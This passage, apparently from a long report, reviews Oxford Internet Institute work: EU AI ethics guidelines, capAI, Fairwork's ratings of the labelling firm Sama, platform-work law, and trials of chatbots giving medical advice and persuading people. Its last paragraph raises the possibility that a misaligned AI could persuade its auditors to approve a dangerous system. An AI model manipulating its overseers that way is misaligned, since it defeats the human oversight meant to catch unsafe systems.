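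Smuha replied that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so it made little sense to blame the group for writing them. EU law already applied to AI, and in June 2019 the same group recommended considering binding rules for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. She added that no stakeholder group could impose its views, because the members adopted the text by consensus. She also said that any member could have written a dissenting opinion. No member did, including Metzinger, who thought the guidelines were still the best in the world on the subject.

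Requiring consensus stops companies from imposing their views, but it also makes it easier for them to resist a firm prohibition. The guidelines advise against going ahead with a system when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, but companies decide whether one exists.

According to Smuha, the group argued longest about whether to name artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can) as an ethical risk. Members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Some doubted that such systems posed a real risk, a view that has since become much harder to defend.

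According to *Times Higher Education*, Metzinger also told university leaders that technology companies were funding academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action. In their 2019 article, Floridi and Cowls disclosed that Facebook, Google and a UK research council had supported Floridi's work. In a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year, Floridi praised the guidelines as a "clear benchmark". He disclosed there that he and Google Europe, which had funded some of his research, were both members of the Expert Group.

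Readers could therefore see the conflict of interest, though not the sums involved. The AI4People paper gives mixed evidence about whose interests it served. The committee warned that "heavy-handed" regulation might stop society from getting the benefits of AI, a warning that would suit a technology company, but it also proposed the oversight agency and compulsory liability insurance for some AI products.

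The charge of ethics washing did not hold up well as a prediction in Europe, since the EU later passed a binding law that bans a few uses outright. In 2020, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh were still complaining, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its White Paper. It is unclear whether the EU would have legislated sooner without the guidelines.

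### Turning principles into checks

In March 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published capAI, a procedure companies could use to check whether an AI system would comply with the Act. The draft left companies to assess most high-risk systems themselves. Under capAI, a team begins with an internal review that follows the system through design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The team then fills in a datasheet for the EU's planned public database of high-risk systems, and can also give customers a scorecard that summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

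A review like this could produce a written record of which kind of fairness the council had chosen for its fraud program, and who had chosen it. The record would help a claimant who wanted to complain, but it would not determine which kind the council should choose.

There is little evidence that anyone uses capAI. No company seems to have published a completed scorecard, and companies have faced little legal pressure to produce one because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies would also have to update the procedure before using it, because it follows a draft of the AI Act that legislators later changed.

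The Expert Group's checklist has had more testing. The group invited organisations to try it in the second half of 2019, and the Commission now offers a version as an online tool. Bayerl (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, compared it with the concerns that practitioners raised about particular AI systems and found a close match. But practitioners classified the same concern differently. Some treated transparency as a principle of its own, for example, and others as part of avoiding bias. This makes little difference to a team that works through the whole checklist, but it makes two companies' results on "fairness" harder to compare, because the word may cover different things in each.

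## Fieldwork and experiments: rating employers and testing chatbots

Companies that use capAI or the Expert Group's checklist assess themselves, whereas Fairwork, a project at the OII and the Berlin Social Science Centre, uses outside researchers. The researchers score companies out of ten on how they treat workers, even when managers refuse to cooperate. Mark Graham, a professor at the OII, directs the project, and local teams from universities, think tanks and other organisations do the fieldwork in each country.

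Fairwork started with companies that hand out work through an app or website, such as taxi and delivery firms. Between 2019 and the EU's negotiations over a law on platform work, its researchers rated 673 platforms in 39 countries and interviewed more than 5,000 workers, according to Fairwork's *Searching for hope beyond the failed EU Directive on Platform Work*. The project is modelled on fair trade, and EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes it as using reputation and consumer power to push companies to change.

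### How a company earns its points

Fairwork scores companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, one for meeting a basic standard and another for meeting a higher one. A company can't earn the second point without the first. For pay, the basic standard is the local minimum wage for every hour worked, and the higher one is a living wage, which should give workers and their dependents a decent life.

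Fairwork researchers collect public information, ask managers for documents, and interview workers. If managers won't take part, the researchers rely on the public information and interviews. In assessments of AI suppliers, external reviewers also score an anonymised summary before everyone agrees on a provisional result. The company sees this result and can send more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final.

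A missing point means only that Fairwork found too little evidence to award it. This rule is sensible because researchers can't force a company to open its files, but a secretive company with decent conditions could score as badly as an abusive one.

AI developers depend on people who label images, check models' answers and remove violent posts. Many of these people work in the offices of outsourcing companies, under managers and on short contracts, so Fairwork adapted its principles to them. An employer must warn workers about traumatic content before they accept a job and protect them from the effects of repeated exposure to it. On long projects, it must offer contracts that last as long as the project. It must also explain any AI systems it uses to manage people, let workers appeal against the systems' decisions, and avoid excessive surveillance.

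### Sama's score

Sama is a data-labelling company with more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Its clients have included Meta, Microsoft and Walmart, and it markets itself as a "responsible AI" company. In 2023 Sama invited Fairwork to assess it and at first earned no points. Fairwork raised the score to five after Sama sent more evidence and made 24 commitments. In a follow-up assessment, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama three points.

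| Principle | 2023 | 2025 | What kept Sama from full points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | Lowest salaries were below independent estimates of a living wage |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | Paid leave and health insurance did not cover casual workers |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | No permanent contracts, and no severance pay when fixed-term contracts ended |
| Management | 0 | 0 | Workers still reported bullying, and new safeguards were not yet working |
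| Representation | 0 | 0 | Sama recognised no independent workers' body |

The lower score doesn't show that Sama got worse, because Fairwork counted promises in 2023 but only what Sama had put into practice in 2025. It could not confirm seven of the 24 commitments. It also found improvements, such as Sama tying the length of contracts to the length of projects and adopting a policy that accepts workers' right to join a union.

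Sama, for example, earned the living wage point in 2023 by committing to pay a living wage. But its calculation of that wage left dependents out of the cost of food, which is usually a poor household's largest expense. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by about 2%, to 30,805 shillings ($238), which was still too low.

Fairwork was not entirely consistent in how it treated promises, though. Sama's workers reported unpaid overtime, because meetings and time spent correcting tasks could fall outside their paid hours. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count that time and told its staff, and Fairwork gave it the first pay point. Fairwork gave no point for Sama's promise to keep complaints out of decisions about contract renewal, because Sama was still putting that change into effect. The overtime policy had gone further than a promise, but announcing it did not prove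 that workers were being paid for the extra hours.

### What the scores cannot show

Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey its whole workforce. They found workers through unions, other contacts and a public call on social media, and interviewed 32 current and recent employees, equivalent to about 1% of the East African workforce. People who answer such a call may well be unhappier or braver than their colleagues. Fairwork's *How can we measure whether gig work is fair work?* describes interviews with a random selection of workers, but the workers interviewed about Sama were not randomly selected.

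Fairwork responds that the interviews are meant to show how a company manages its work and whether its policies operate as intended, not to be representative. Several workers described "benching", in which Sama leaves people without pay while they wait for a new contract, and 32 interviews are enough to establish that this happens. But they can't show how many people it happens to, or whether bullying became more common between 2023 and 2025.

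It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rating. Sama changed its overtime policy after Fairwork criticised it, and the criticism probably contributed. But Sama was also facing lawsuits over content moderation it had done for Meta until March 2023, and Kenyan data workers were organising. Separating the effects of these pressures would require comparing rated companies with similar unrated ones.

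According to Fairwork's *Impact* page, 88 companies have agreed to make 443 changes as a result of its work. 140 of the changes concern management, such as better appeals processes, and only 37 concern representation. Creative Words, a translation platform, made 14 changes in 2023 and became the first platform to score ten out of ten. But companies may not make every change they agree to, and Fairwork was unable to confirm some of those at Sama. If the same share were unconfirmed at every company, that would be about 130 of the 443, though one company is a poor basis for an estimate.

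Public scores probably influence employers less in AI than in taxis, because a passenger can choose an app by its score but someone using a chatbot rarely knows who labelled its training data. Fairwork has therefore started a certification scheme that encourages companies that buy data work to include its standards in their supplier contracts. These buyers seem a better target than suppliers, who may struggle to offer secure jobs when their clients buy short projects.

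### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs a worker, the platform must prove that the person is not an employee, although each country decides what counts as control. Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that manage them, and workers can contest important decisions and have a human review them. The transparency rules also cover the self-employed, and Fairwork thinks they go beyond the GDPR.

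National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that only four did so. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as three of them in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

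During negotiations over the Directive, Bertolini, Alyanak and colleagues made six requests on Fairwork's behalf, and the final text partly met some of them. They wanted the law to presume that every platform worker was an employee, but the Directive's presumption depends on national definitions. They also wanted clear rules on subcontractors, but the Directive requires governments to make platforms share liability and doesn't specify how. They asked for a minimum wage and basic social security for people who are genuinely self-employed, but the Directive gave these workers rights over algorithms instead.

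Even where the text matches a request, Fairwork can't take much credit. Bertolini and colleagues themselves wrote that the existing proposals already included a presumption of employment and rules on algorithms. Fairwork did have access to the people writing the law. Valeria Pulignano, who leads its research in Belgium, belonged to a task force under Elisabetta Gualmini, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the legislation. Another researcher presented findings at the Parliament in 2023. Neither fact shows that Fairwork's work changed the text, and the project admits that it can be difficult to trace specific policies directly to its research.

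### The international standard

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against and the UK abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention binds only countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to be in force before mid-2027. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance.

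The convention covers employees and self-employed people, including those who label data or moderate content through a platform. When an automated decision costs them pay or closes their account, they can ask for a written explanation and a review with appropriate human involvement. Governments only have to consider a minimum wage for the self-employed, a measure Fairwork had wanted in the EU.

Sama's office staff may fall outside the convention, which defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work on request (quoted in De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). Sama runs delivery centres and employs people on fixed-term contracts, so it looks more like an ordinary employer.

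Fairwork led a manifesto in 2022 to inform the ILO's discussions. But the ILO had earlier hosted one of the first meetings to establish Fairwork's principles, and several of the project's thresholds cite ILO standards. Similarities between the convention and the principles are therefore weak evidence that Fairwork influenced the ILO. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, had a more direct role. The International Trade Union Confederation asked him to draft a convention to support the negotiations, and he assisted the workers' side during the talks.

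### Chatbots as medical advisers

Researchers at the OII have also run randomised trials, which isolate causes much better than interviews do. The institute's Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi led one on whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about an illness. The results appeared in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

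The trial had 1,298 participants in the UK. They read scenarios that doctors had written, such as one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. They had to name what might be wrong and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

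When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

In the conversations, people left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones without users being able to tell which were which. When two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one chatbot advised lying down in a dark room and another advised getting emergency care.

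All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Greater capability alone may not fix the problem, because the old models could already identify the conditions but users didn't get that information from them. A newer model might do better by asking users more questions, but medical exams wouldn't test for that. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found chatbots about as effective as internet searches at increasing people's political knowledge.

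### Chatbots against champion debaters

Chatbots do very well at persuasion, which depends much less on what the user tells them than medical advice does. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to influence a total of 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg works at the OII and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and supported the study. The OII's ethics committee approved the study, and the OII's former director Helen Margetts is a co-author.

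In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly matched them with a human or an AI for a text conversation, without revealing which it was, and asked for the rating again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

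Compared with the control group, ordinary people recruited online shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI shifted it by about 13 points. The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

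The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

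This restriction changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a real campaign team with a file of stock answers might close some of the gap. Still, earlier work also suggests that information is important. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites large experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to individuals, although another study found that tailoring helped.

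In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a UK firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues call the AI more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants were also giving away part of a small windfall, which is easier than giving away their own money.

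In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

One conversation therefore has little lasting effect on most people's politics. Repeated conversations might have more, but the experiments did not test this. The researchers also raise the possibility that an AI system with misaligned goals could persuade its auditors. Even persuasion that fades quickly could do harm in that case, because an auditor who is convinced for an afternoon could approve a dangerous system.
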